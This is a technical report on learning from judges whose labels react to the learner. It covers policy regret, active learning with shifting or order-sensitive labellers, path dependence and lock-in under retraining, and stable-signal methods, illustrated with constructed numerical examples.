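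No first prediction is safe with every judge. Predicting 0.4 first works with the coin-tossing judge, but not with her mirror image, who tosses coins after a first prediction of 0.5 or lower and otherwise always answers 1. A learner that doesn't know which judge it faces can randomise its first prediction, but with at least one of the two it will still lose an average of 1/8 or more per case, because it can't change that prediction once the judge's answers reveal which one she is.

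Learning becomes possible again if the judge reacts only to the current model and the last m models. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches and use one model throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the judge labels as if that model had always been in use. If m is 5 and each batch has 100 rounds, at most 5 per cent of the labels still reflect an earlier model. An ordinary algorithm can then choose a model for each batch based on its average loss. This is close to delayed retraining, which also waits for the effect of the old model to fade.

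Longer batches give cleaner labels but fewer chances to improve. With the best batch length, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). The learner then needs eight times as many rounds to halve its policy regret per round, compared with four times as many to halve its ordinary regret per round. Dekel and colleagues showed in 2014 that this rate is the best possible for a learner that sees only the loss of the model it used. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) analyses opponents of this kind when losses may also drift, and its analysis includes learners that see the loss of every option.

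A learner that receives labels is in between. It can calculate how any other model would have scored on the labels the judge gave, but it can't see the labels she would have given after a different history.

### When the two measures conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret, even though policy regret may seem the more demanding standard. They also prove that in some settings a learner cannot keep both low.

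The conflict arises even with a constructed judge who remembers only last week's model. Models A and B disagree on 40 per cent of cases, and there the judge always sides with B. On the other 60 per cent, she agrees with both models after a week of A and with neither after a week of B. The error rate is therefore 40 per cent if the company always uses A and 60 per cent if it always uses B. But on any given week's labels, B makes 40 points fewer errors than A, so a learner with low ordinary regret must use B almost all the time, which brings its error rate close to 60 per cent. A learner that stays with A has the lowest long-run error rate available, even though B would make fewer errors on every set of labels it collects.

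Arora and colleagues argue that such conflicts are less likely when the other side pursues its own interests instead of trying to hurt the learner. In a repeated game between two players, they show that both kinds of regret stay low if each player uses an algorithm with low ordinary regret that reacts only slightly to a few changed moves, as many standard algorithms do. However, their version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m moves and leaves the earlier history as it was, so it can miss the long-run effect of queries on a judge who hardly changes over ten rounds but changes a great deal over a thousand.

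Even full policy regret can fail to detect that the learner set the judge's standard. In a final constructed example, the learner labels the first case, and the judge gives the same label to every case from then on. If the learner begins with "forbidden" and repeats it, the judge agrees every time, so the learner makes no errors and its regret is zero. Its policy regret is also zero, because no fixed answer could have done better. Both measures would also be zero if the learner began with "allowed" and repeated that, but the opposite standard would be in force. Neither measure detects the learner's influence, because both count only errors and this judge never disagrees. An investigator could discover it by giving different first answers to several judges of this kind and comparing their later labels.

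## Active learning when the questions shape the answers

In the last three sections, the learner influenced the judge through the model it deployed. An active learner can also influence her through its questions, because it chooses which cases she labels. Letting the learner choose can make it more accurate with fewer labels, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010). This matters because labels take a lot of work to collect. The roughly 15 million labels in the image collection ImageNet took 48,940 annotators more than two years (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

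### Binary search for a threshold

Suppose each of the medicines reviewer's drafts has a score from 0 to 1, and she forbids every draft above a threshold that the learner does not know. The learner first asks about a draft at 0.5. If she forbids it, her threshold is lower, and the learner next asks about 0.25. If she allows it, the learner next asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the possible range for the threshold, so ten questions narrow it to a width of 1/1024.

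Binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to locate a threshold to within ε. A learner that gets labels for randomly drawn cases needs on the order of 1/ε, because few random cases fall near the threshold (Wang and Dughmi, 2026, *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*). For an accuracy of one thousandth, binary search needs about ten labels instead of about a thousand.

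The remaining range is a *version space*, the set of candidate rules that fit every label so far. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) applies the idea to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no checks. Its learner asks questions until only one tree is left, which the paper treats as the target.

Some kinds of standard don't allow such savings. If the reviewer forbids only one narrow band of scores, and the band could be in any of n places, the learner may have to check nearly all of them. Wang and Dughmi also show that the savings can depend on whether the learner may invent cases. Suppose a straight line separates forbidden from allowed drafts on a chart of two features, such as specificity and dose. A learner that can only pick from a pool of existing drafts may need on the order of 1/ε labels, while one that can make up drafts needs on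 the order of log(1/ε). A long-standing objection is that invented cases can be unnatural and hard to interpret. They also risk leading a reactive judge to adjust her standard to drafts that would never have come up in use.

In Wang and Dughmi's setting, each question may depend on all the earlier questions and answers, but each answer depends only on the case x being labeled. The label is f(x) for a rule f that never changes.

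### Judges who take time to decide

"Reactive oracle" is not an established name for a research topic, but one of the nearest models appears in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016). In its example, a person sorts web pages into basketball and other topics. She finds most pages easy until she meets one about basketball jerseys and cannot decide. After seeing more pages like it, she suddenly decides how to label all of them. Kulesza and colleagues had observed such moments in the work on concept evolution described earlier.

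In the model, the judge can label cases in some regions and answers "I don't know" in others. Each new case from an unknown region has a probability β of giving her an epiphany, after which she can permanently label the whole region. The learner draws random cases and asks only about those on which the rules in its version space disagree. An "I don't know" leaves the version space unchanged. The learner stops once the remaining rules disagree on at most a share ε of cases.

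With one unknown region, waiting for the epiphany adds at most about (3/β) ln(4/δ) questions, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If β and δ are both 0.05, this is about 263 questions, although the average wait is only 20. The full bound also includes the questions needed to learn the known region separately. If the unknown region is small enough, the learner can finish without an epiphany.

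The questions affect only the timing of this judge's answers. When the epiphany comes, she gives the labels that a fixed target rule had already assigned. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the identity and order of earlier questions can influence answers, but they leave this out of their model. Suppose instead that her decision about jerseys depends on the page that prompts it. A team's official shop leads her to count all jersey pages as basketball, and a fashion magazine leads her to exclude them. The average wait would be the same, but the learned rule would depend on which page prompted her decision.

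*Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) studies learners that may ask for another label on a case that already has one, so it is less close to the subject of this report than its name suggests. The learner has to choose between relabelling a case to correct a possible mistake and labelling a new one. A standard method that always picks the case about which the current classifier is least certain may choose the same labelled case forever, because one more label rarely changes the majority verdict. Lin and colleagues instead pick the case whose next label could change the classifier most.

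Additional labels help when the true rule is fixed and annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 94 per cent of the time. But if five reviewers have all become stricter after reading the same batch of mild replies, a majority vote preserves the shift. Gruber and colleagues criticise work on relabelling for treating disagreement as error when it may reflect reasonable differences between people. A shared order effect is a different problem, because it can change the labels without causing any disagreement.

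### Twenty questions without a word

A party game illustrates more clearly a judge whose standard forms during questioning. In *Law Without Law*, the physicist Wheeler (1983) describes a round of twenty questions in which he was the guesser. While he was out of the room, the other players agreed not to choose a word. Each could answer yes or no freely, but had to have in mind some word that fitted that answer and all the earlier ones. The answers came more and more slowly. Eventually he asked whether the word was "cloud", and everyone said yes and laughed.

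Worst-case limits on the number of questions still hold in this game. Suppose a guesser has a strategy that finds any word on a list within 20 questions if the other players choose it in advance. The guesser uses this strategy in the surprise version, which ends with "cloud". Every answer fits "cloud", so players who had chosen that word in advance would have given the same answers to the same questions. With the same strategy, the surprise version therefore can't last longer than the longest ordinary game. If every question halves the list, 20 questions are enough for about a million words.

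The argument carries over to any judge whose labels always fit at least one rule in the learner's version space. Within the usual number of questions, the learner finds a rule that fits all her labels. But even when only one decision tree remains in the version space, the learner can't conclude that the judge had it in mind beforehand. Wheeler points out that different questions would have produced a different word, but that the guesser only partly determined the word, since much also depended on the players' answers.

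The learner also cannot test this by checking whether the labels are consistent. Binary search asks only about cases inside the remaining range, where either answer is possible, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. If the reviewer tossed a coin for each of ten labels, the search would still end with a threshold that fits all ten. Huang and colleagues' learner has the same limitation when every rule in its version space must fit all the labels, because it asks only about cases where those rules disagree.

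### The same judge, searched in two orders

In a constructed example, a judge's threshold starts at 0.3 and moves halfway to each case she is asked about. The threshold never passes the case, so her label is the same before and after the move. One learner runs an ordinary binary search that starts at 0.5. Another asks about 0.2 first and then runs a binary search on the remaining range.

| Question | Search from 0.5 | Her threshold afterwards | Search from 0.2 | Her threshold afterwards |
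|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, forbidden | 0.4 | 0.2, allowed | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25, allowed | 0.325 | 0.6, forbidden | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.375, forbidden | 0.35 | 0.4, allowed | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.313, allowed | 0.331 | 0.5, forbidden | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.344, forbidden | 0.338 | 0.45, allowed | 0.453 |
| 6 | 0.328, allowed | 0.333 | 0.475, forbidden | 0.464 |

The search from 0.5 approaches 0.333 and the search from 0.2 approaches 0.467. In both, every label fits the final answer, and the judge's own threshold ends up there too, so she would agree with the result if the learner showed it to her. But a draft at 0.4 would be forbidden after one search and allowed after the other.

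The results also reveal very little about her original threshold. Once she has forbidden 0.5, her threshold has moved halfway to 0.5 and must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so she will allow 0.25. Her threshold then moves below 0.375, so she will forbid 0.375, and the labels alternate from then on. The search from 0.5 therefore ends at 0.333 for any judge of this kind who starts below 0.5, and at 0.667 for any who starts above it. Only her first answer depends on where she started, so the learner finds out nothing more about her original threshold after that, however many questions it asks.

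A weaker reaction distorts the results much less. If her threshold moves only a tenth of the way to each case, the two searches end at about 0.322 and 0.329. Both are still above 0.3, but they are so close that the order hardly matters. The published experiments on order effects do not establish which of these judges is more like a real reviewer.

### Guarantees that need more than consistent answers

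A worst-case limit on the number of questions holds for every sequence of consistent answers, however the judge arrives at them. Statistical guarantees usually require more than consistency. One example is a standard correction for the bias that arises when an active learner labels an unrepresentative selection of cases. As the blog post *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* describes it, the learner chooses cases with known probabilities and weights each labelled case by the inverse of its probability, so a case with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times.

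Suppose 500 of 1,000 drafts are mild and 500 are risky. The learner gets labels for all the risky drafts and 125 of the mild ones, so it gives each mild label a weight of four. If the reviewer forbids 40 per cent of mild drafts whatever else she reads, she forbids 50 of the 125, and the learner correctly estimates that she would forbid 200 of the 500. But if reading so many risky drafts makes her more lenient and she forbids only 25, the estimate is 100. The weights correct for how many mild drafts she saw, but they can't recover the labels she would have given after an ordinary mix of drafts.

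Even randomly drawn cases give weaker guarantees if the judge adapts her standard to them. Suppose a learner has labels for 500 random drafts and sets its threshold at the highest score the judge allowed. If the judge fixed her threshold beforehand, the learner misses it by more than 0.01 only if none of the drafts fell in the 0.01 just below it, which has probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If she instead reads the whole batch first and places her threshold at the top of the widest gap between scores, the learner misses it by the width of that gap, which is more than 0.01 in about 97 per cent of batches.

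More labels can solve this problem. With about 1,200 random drafts, all the gaps are probably narrower than 0.01, so the learner will be accurate wherever she puts her threshold. It will then match the standard she adopted for this batch, which may not be the standard she held before she read it.

### Predicting labels that depend on history

In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) prove results about judges whose labels may depend on earlier cases, earlier labels and the learner's earlier predictions. The learner predicts the label of each case as it arrives, without choosing the cases, and then sees the judge's label. The learner's score is ordinary regret, counted in mistakes.

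The learner has a *simulator*, a program that generates sample sequences of possible cases. If the labels follow a fixed threshold and the simulator is accurate, the learner can keep its regret over T cases to the order of log T, given enough samples. This guarantee fails if the judge may choose her threshold after seeing the first case. However many sequences the learner draws, some process makes its expected regret at least T/8.

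The proof divides the scale into N stretches, where N is the number of samples the learner draws. For each stretch it prepares a sequence of cases that follows a random binary search, then picks one of these sequences to use. The judge identifies the sequence from its first case and labels every case by a threshold that fits that search. There is at least a one in four chance that none of the learner's samples shows the sequence in use. If so, the learner can't predict any label better than chance, and it gets half of them wrong on average. The judge is consistent throughout, and only the first case affects her standard.

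A better simulator, which takes the cases seen so far and samples how the sequence might continue, removes this obstacle. Voitovych and colleagues prove that it lets the learner keep regret for thresholds to the order of √T, so regret per case tends to zero. In the construction above, the learner could generate the rest of the search from the first case and work out which thresholds are still worth distinguishing. The result also holds when no single threshold fits all the labels.

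This result does not carry over to active learning, because it requires that, given the past cases, future cases do not depend on the judge's labels or the learner's predictions. Binary search violates this condition at every step, since each answer determines the next question. A retrained chatbot also violates it when its new replies become the next cases. Voitovych and colleagues show that if the cases follow a random binary search and each label matches the direction of the next step, every learner has an expected regret of at least T/2, even if it knows exactly how the cases are generated.

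The positive result also bounds only ordinary regret, not policy regret. The learner may predict the judge's labels well even if a different first case would have led the judge to give different labels.

### Repeating cases within one session

When engineers have only one labelling session, the simplest way to check whether the order of questions matters is to ask about some cases twice. If a label changes, either something about the judge has changed or her answers are noisy.

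A repeated draft reveals a shift in the judge's threshold only if it lies between her old and new thresholds. Suppose the judge whose threshold moves halfway labels a draft at 0.35 before and after each search. She forbids it before both searches. After the search from 0.5 she still forbids it, since her threshold is 0.333, but after the search from 0.2 she allows it. Engineers don't know in advance where those thresholds will be, so they would need to repeat drafts across the whole scale, and each repeated draft is another question that may influence her.

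Repeating the search doesn't expose the problem here, because this judge gives the same answers when the learner asks the same questions in the same order. A standard reliability check would show perfect agreement. Changing the context can expose the problem. After the search from 0.2, one question about a draft at 0.9 moves her threshold to about 0.683. If the learner then asks about 0.6 again, she allows it, although she forbade it during the search.

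Real judges also remember their earlier labels and may repeat them to appear consistent, which hides a shift in their judgment. Random noise, like that in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, can instead look like a shift. Engineers therefore need a baseline, such as how often judges change their answers after a series of neutral cases. Even if judges change their answers clearly more often than that, the cause may be fatigue.

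### Random orders and fresh judges

Engineers can give several judges the same cases in different orders, assigned at random, and compare the labels. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the order. The test needs many judges, however. If half of them forbid a draft after one order and 60 per cent after another, the engineers need nearly 400 judges in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

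Active learning complicates the comparison because judges who answer differently then receive different questions. Engineers can randomise the first question and give all the judges a common set of cases at the end. This test can still miss a reaction if some judges move towards the cases they see and others move away, because these shifts may cancel out in the average. It also misses anything that affects every group equally. For example, every judge may become stricter if all the question orders contain few risky drafts.

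Detecting an order effect does not correct it. In the constructed example, the average of the two results is 0.4, which is further from her original 0.3 than the result of the search that started at 0.5. Using more random orders would make the average more precise, but not necessarily closer to 0.3.

A more direct comparison uses judges who have not seen the learner's questions. If the search from 0.2 ends with a threshold of 0.467, engineers can show a draft at 0.4 to new judges whose thresholds also start at 0.3. These judges forbid the draft, although the learned rule allows it. Each new judge should label only one draft, or at least have her first label analysed separately, because any later label would follow an earlier query.

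The learner can also run the whole search with a new judge for every question. If all the judges start with a threshold of 0.3, the search converges to 0.3 in the usual number of questions. This needs one judge per label, and it can fail when judges differ. If the first judge has a threshold of 0.6, she allows the draft at 0.5, and the search then only tests drafts above 0.5. The other judges forbid all of these, so the search converges to 0.5, which again fits every label. Asking several new judges each question and taking the majority answer would reduce this risk. This is easy if the judge is a language model, since every new conversation starts without the earlier questions.

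New judges who use the same chatbot at work may share the shift that the engineers are trying to detect, which would make their agreement with the learned rule misleading. If the new judges disagree with the rule, the learner's questions may have changed the original judge's standard, or the new judges may have held a different standard from the start. To distinguish these two explanations, engineers can recruit all the judges from the same pool and randomly assign them to answer either the learner's questions or none before they label the test drafts.

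## When the final standard depends on the starting point

In one of the constructed searches, a judge with an original threshold of 0.3 ended at 0.333 or 0.467, depending on which case the learner asked about first. Over many rounds of retraining, the first deployed model can also affect the final standard. *Path dependence* means that the final standard depends on the starting model or the order of questions.

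A judge may react to every model and still reach the same final standard from any starting point. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes processes whose next outcome depends on the past from processes whose long-run equilibrium does. The medicines reviewer with the cutoff 2 + θ/2 reacts to the filter in every round, but with retraining, the reviewer's and the filter's cutoffs both converge to 4, whether the first filter blocks everything or nothing. If a judge instead gives every case the label that the learner gave the first case, that label determines the final standard.

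Chance can also decide the final standard. Suppose a reviewer follows her own precedents, forbidding a borderline draft with a probability equal to the share of such drafts she has forbidden before. The count starts with two imaginary drafts, one forbidden and one allowed, so if she forbids the first real draft, she forbids the second with probability 2/3. This process is called a Pólya urn. Her rate of forbidding eventually settles, but every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Page points out that only the number of earlier decisions of each kind matters here, not their order. He describes a looser influence of the past in common law, where courts give weight to early decisions but can overturn them.

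*Lock-in* means that a process has settled on one option and is hard to move. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can lock an economy into one technology even when another would have been more efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not undo the lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) found that the result can be inefficient even if every individual choice is rational.

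### Users who pick and a generator that learns from the picks

Lock-in can also arise between a generative model and its users. In the work of Wei and colleagues described earlier, users' taste follows the generator's output, and developers retrain the generator on the users' picks, which moves its output toward their taste.

Let pₜ(x) be the share of item x in the output of round t, and rₜ(x) its score, the product of the users' taste vector and the item's feature vector. An item's chance of being the users' pick from a set of candidates is proportional to exp(τrₜ(x)), where τ sets how sharply they choose. If each set is large, retraining changes the shares to

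pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η)p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) exp(τrₜ(x))/Aₜ.

Here Aₜ is the average of exp(τrₜ) over the current output, which makes the shares add up to 1. The distribution p_ref describes fixed *reference data*, such as real photographs, and η is the share of the training data that comes from users' picks. Taste then moves a fraction b of the way to the average features of the new output, as in the earlier rule, with b in place of β.

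Without reference data (η = 1), any item, even one that users disliked at the start, can be the end state. If the generator produces only one item, users can't pick anything else, so retraining reproduces it. Users' taste then moves until it matches the item's features, after which nothing changes. A mixture of items can stay unchanged through a round only if users score everything in it equally.

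A constructed example shows how one item wins. A chatbot gives blunt or mild replies, and the two kinds have no features in common. Users start with a taste of 0.6 for blunt replies and 0.4 for mild ones, and the example sets τ = 5 and b = 0.1. The table compares a chatbot that starts with equal shares of both kinds with one that starts with 1 per cent blunt replies.

| Round | Blunt share, equal start | Taste for blunt | Blunt share, 1% start | Taste for blunt |
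|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 1% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.61 | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.64 | 4.0% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.67 | 3.8% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.71 | 2.2% | 0.40 |

From the equal start, blunt replies take over. From the other start, users at first pick blunt replies more often than those replies appear in the output, but they read so many mild ones that they come to prefer them before blunt replies can catch up. Mild replies then take over, although both groups of users began with the same preference for blunt ones.

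If the users' taste stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, blunt replies would win from both starting models. Each round would multiply the odds of a blunt reply by about 2.7, so even a model that began with 1 per cent blunt replies would give mostly blunt replies after five rounds. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model only because taste changes.

Wei and colleagues prove that an item locks in if it already makes up nearly all of the output and the users' taste is close to its features. The share of all other items then shrinks geometrically. In the example, the theorem applies only if blunt replies make up more than 87.5 per cent of the output at the start, so it doesn't guarantee lock-in from an equal start. Lock-in takes longer if users choose from only two candidates at a time. Users can't tell apart two items with identical features, so a mixture of the two can persist.

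### Reference data as an anchor

Reference data add the same distribution to every training round, whatever the chatbot did before. If reference data make up enough of the training data, two chatbots with different histories become more alike with each round until both reach the same end state.

The amount of reference data needed depends on how strongly users select. Suppose the reference data contain equal shares of blunt and mild replies. If reference data make up a tenth of the training data, the chatbot in the constructed example ends with about 95 or 5 per cent blunt replies, depending on the start. If they make up half, it ends with 73 or 27 per cent. If they make up more than about 71 per cent, it ends with 50 per cent from any start.

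The general theorem of Wei and colleagues demands far more. It guarantees a unique end state if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

At τ = 5, the limit on users' picks is then less than one part in ten billion of the training data. At τ = 1, it is still below 0.3 per cent. The theorem has to cover the worst possible set of items and features, and Wei and colleagues note that developers can exceed its limit in practice.

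When users don't select the outputs, much less reference data is enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a language model that learns from a mixture of real text and its own unselected output. If a tenth of each new training set is real, the distance between the model and the real text falls by 10 per cent per round, wherever the model starts. With the same share of reference data, the constructed chatbot can stay at 95 per cent blunt replies because users' picks restore the imbalance that the reference data reduce.

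Keeping all old data slows this convergence. Hardt considers a developer who adds fixed amounts of real and generated text to a growing pool each round. If a tenth of the added text is real, halving the remaining distance eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. The early model's output stays in the pool, so the influence of the starting point fades slowly.

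### Lock-in in images and text

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on real generators, but with simulated users. A formula made these users' picks, based on a classifier's estimate of what each output showed.

In the main experiment, the generator made small images in ten classes, including airplanes and cats. In each of 20 rounds, it produced 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000, and the researchers retrained it on those picks. When the users initially preferred only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 per cent of the training data were real images, evenly divided among the classes, the output stayed close to even with either initial preference. With 50 per cent real images, airplanes levelled off at around half of the output.

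A second image generator shifted toward airplanes more slowly. They reached 58 to 59 per cent of its output after ten rounds in three repeated runs, and the images became blurry as errors accumulated. The researchers also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on news in four topics. When the simulated users preferred sports, sports made up more than 90 per cent of its output within ten rounds, and a preference for science and technology had a similar effect. Reference data reduced the concentration here too, but less smoothly. GPT-2's output was uneven even when the researchers trained it only on real news divided evenly among the topics.

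These experiments provide better evidence about generators than about changing judges. In the main runs, the simulated taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the average output each round. At that rate, it would close 18 per cent of a fixed gap in 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between mixtures to the share of reference data, because taste developed similarly in every mixture. The images would probably have been nearly the same if the users' taste had never changed. The different winners came from different initial tastes, so the runs did not test whether different starting generators would lead the same users to different standards.

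Lock-in came later than in the main run when users adapted faster, with their taste moving 30 per cent of the way towards the output in each round. Their taste first followed the balanced output, which weakened their preference for airplanes. That preference grew stronger again as airplanes became more common, and the output then concentrated.

### Who chooses the reference data

When only one end state is possible, the starting point doesn't affect it, but the reference data still do. Suppose reference data make up three quarters of the constructed chatbot's training data, and only a fifth of the reference data are blunt replies. The chatbot then ends with about 15 per cent blunt replies from any start, even if its users preferred blunt replies at first.

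Wei and colleagues use this dependence deliberately, in a method that chooses the cheapest reference data expected to keep selected kinds of output above a minimum share. In one test, the goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at or above 8 per cent each while the simulated users preferred airplanes. The method chose reference data with about 24 per cent of each protected class and a few automobiles, and left out the other five classes. When this data made up a third of the training set, all four protected classes were above 8 per cent after 20 rounds. Reference data divided evenly among the ten classes missed the goal for all four, even at half of the training set.

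The method was less exact for text. The researchers wanted world news to make up at least 15 per cent of GPT-2's output, but it reached 14 per cent, even after they adjusted the target for the model's imperfect learning.

The researchers call this steering value-neutral, because a developer could also use it to filter out particular content. A company could choose reference data that preserve frank medical answers or data that remove them. In both cases, retraining would approach a single standard from any starting point, so we could not tell from convergence which choice was better.

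### A stable signal in the judge's labels

Reference data are an anchor that the company supplies. Hardt's main results concern a judge who supplies one herself, because part of each label does not depend on the model. If the deployed model predicts h(x) for case x, her expected label is

s(x) + βh(x).

The *stable signal* s(x) is the part of the label that the model does not affect, and β measures how strongly the prediction influences the judge. In Hardt's example, the label is how long people watch a video. The video's quality contributes the stable signal, and a high prediction adds to the watch time because the platform displays the video more prominently.

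With squared error, retraining replaces each prediction with the expected label, as in the coin example:

fₜ₊₁ = s + βfₜ.

The stable point is s/(1 − β) if β is not 1. Each round multiplies the distance to this point by β, so retraining converges if β lies between −1 and 1. This derivation assumes a model flexible enough to fit each case separately and so many labels that random variation in them has no effect. The mix of cases can change with every deployment, as long as each kind of case still appears.

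In a constructed example, a positive score means the judge leans towards forbidding a reply, and a negative score means she leans towards allowing it. The table shows four judges, with retraining starting from a score of 0.

| Signal | β | Successive models | Stable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.4, reached from any start |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | every score |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | none |
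| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 | −0.4, not reached from other starts |

For the judge with signal 0.2 and β = 0.5, the final score of 0.4 does not depend on the starting model. Half of that score comes from the model's influence, but the ranking of replies still follows her signal. For example, a reply with a signal of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.2, so it still ranks below the first.

The judge with no signal and β = 1 is the echo chamber described earlier, in which every starting standard is already stable. If her signal is 0.2 and β is still 1, her score is always 0.2 above the model's, so the two scores are never equal.

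Scores that grow without limit can't represent the share of replies that the judge forbids, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. Hardt shows that the same update holds for yes-or-no labels if the signal and the predictions are log-odds and the learner uses the usual logarithmic loss. A final score of 0.4 then means that the judge forbids about 60 per cent of such replies.

### A penalty for strong influence

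If β is greater than 1, each round adds to the distance from the stable point. Hardt restores convergence by adding a penalty δf² to the squared error, which pulls predictions towards 0. For a single case, the learner now minimises the expected value of (f − y)² + δf², where y is the label. Setting the derivative to zero gives

fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ)/(1 + δ),

with the fixed point s/(1 + δ − β). The distance to this point now shrinks by a factor of β/(1 + δ) per round, so a large enough δ makes retraining converge however strong the influence is.

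For the judge with signal 0.2 and β = 1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 gives successive models of 0, 0.1, 0.175 and 0.231, which approach 0.4. When β is the same for every case, ranking the cases by the limit gives the same order as ranking them by the stable signal.

The limit is not stable in the original sense, because this judge's average label is 0.8 when the model predicts 0.4. The model that matches her labels predicts −0.4, which has the opposite sign from her signal. At −0.4, the model's influence outweighs her own leaning, and she agrees to allow replies that she would otherwise lean towards forbidding. A company that insisted on a stable model without the penalty would therefore reverse her signal.

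A larger penalty also shrinks the final score, from 0.4 at δ = 1 to 0.133 at δ = 2. If the filter blocks everything above a fixed score, the engineers' choice of δ can determine whether it blocks this reply. For the judge with no signal and β = 1, any penalty takes the score to 0 from any start. This removes the path dependence, but the penalty alone then determines the final standard.

If only the ranking matters, the learner can instead rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal, provided the influence is positive and the same across cases and the first model is not exactly the opposite of the signal. When the influence is nine times as strong as the signal, his measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so it falls tenfold within 22 rounds.

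### Reading the signal from successive models

Engineers don't need to wait for convergence to find β and the signal. They can compare how much the model changed in two successive retrainings. The signal is the same in both, so it cancels out of the difference, and only the influence remains:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = (β/(1 + δ))(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

The constructed example with signal 0.2 and β = 0.5 has no penalty, and its first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The second change is half as large as the first, so β = 0.5. The judge's average label under the first model was 0.2, and the model contributed 0.5 × 0 = 0 to it, so the signal is 0.2. From these two values, the engineers can calculate the stable score of 0.4 without deploying more models.

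The engineers can't calculate β and the signal from two steps if the model does not move. A model that starts at 0.6 stays there with the judge who copies every score, but it would also stay there with a judge whose signal is 0.6 and whom the model does not influence. Adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 lets the engineers tell the two judges apart. With the copying judge, the models become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.267, so the engineers can calculate that β = 1 and the signal is 0. With the other judge, the model goes from 0.6 to 0.4 and stays there, so β = 0.

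These calculations need accurate measurements. If the second and third models in the first example are each off by up to 0.02, the estimate of β could lie anywhere between 0.27 and 0.78, and the calculated stable score between 0.30 and 0.81. Later rounds give less reliable estimates because the changes between models become smaller while the errors may not. The influence is therefore best measured in the early rounds.

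### When the model's influence varies

If β differs between cases, the stable score of a case is s(x)/(1 − β(x)). Hardt notes that this score need not be proportional to the signal and can have the opposite sign. Suppose the judge's signal towards forbidding a reply is 0.3 for a reply about sedatives and 0.2 for one about vitamins. If β is 0.4 for sedatives and 0.8 for vitamins, the stable scores are 0.5 and 1.0. The filter then treats the vitamin reply as riskier, because the judge relies more on the model in cases about vitamins.

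A penalty of δ = 1 changes the scores to about 0.19 and 0.17, which restores the original order. A stronger penalty further reduces the differences in influence, but it also pushes all scores towards zero. Engineers can still apply the two-step calculation to each case separately if β stays constant over time.

This calculation doesn't work when influence changes over time. Hardt proves that the starting model still loses its effect if influence stays below a fixed limit that is less than 1 + δ, but the models may follow the changing judge instead of settling. In a constructed example without a penalty, β stays at 0.5, but the signal rises from 0.2 to 0.3 after the first round. The first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Engineers who assume a constant judge would calculate β = 1 from these models and conclude that no stable standard exists.

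A third retraining would reveal this mistake, because the next score would be 0.5 rather than the 0.6 expected if β were 1. But engineers who don't know how the judge changes can't tell from these models alone how much of the movement they caused.

### Judges without a signal of their own

A judge who forms her standard during questioning may have no stable signal. The players in Wheeler's game had no word in mind before he asked. If a reviewer likewise has no view on a new kind of reply until she sees the first model's prediction, no part of her standard is independent of the learner. Hardt assumes the signal exists and provides no way to test this.

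The two-step calculation can still return a signal for such a judge. In a constructed example, the judge never forgets the first model, and her expected score for a case is 0.4 times the first model's score plus 0.5 times the current model's. If the first model scores a case at 0.6, the next two score it at 0.54 and 0.51. Engineers would correctly calculate β = 0.5 from these scores, but they would also calculate a stable signal of 0.24. If the first model had scored the case at 0.2 instead, they would have calculated 0.08.

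Engineers could detect the problem by randomly assigning different first models to similar judges and comparing the calculated signals, much like the test for question order. More retraining would not reveal it, because the later models continue to fit the formula perfectly.

Even real evidence can lose its effect on beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of users and a language model that estimate an unknown quantity from a steady stream of new, unbiased measurements. In each round, the language model also learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from its answer. Neither side accounts for its own earlier evidence already being part of the other's belief, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

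Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own. If the number of users times λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, then with probability 1 the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

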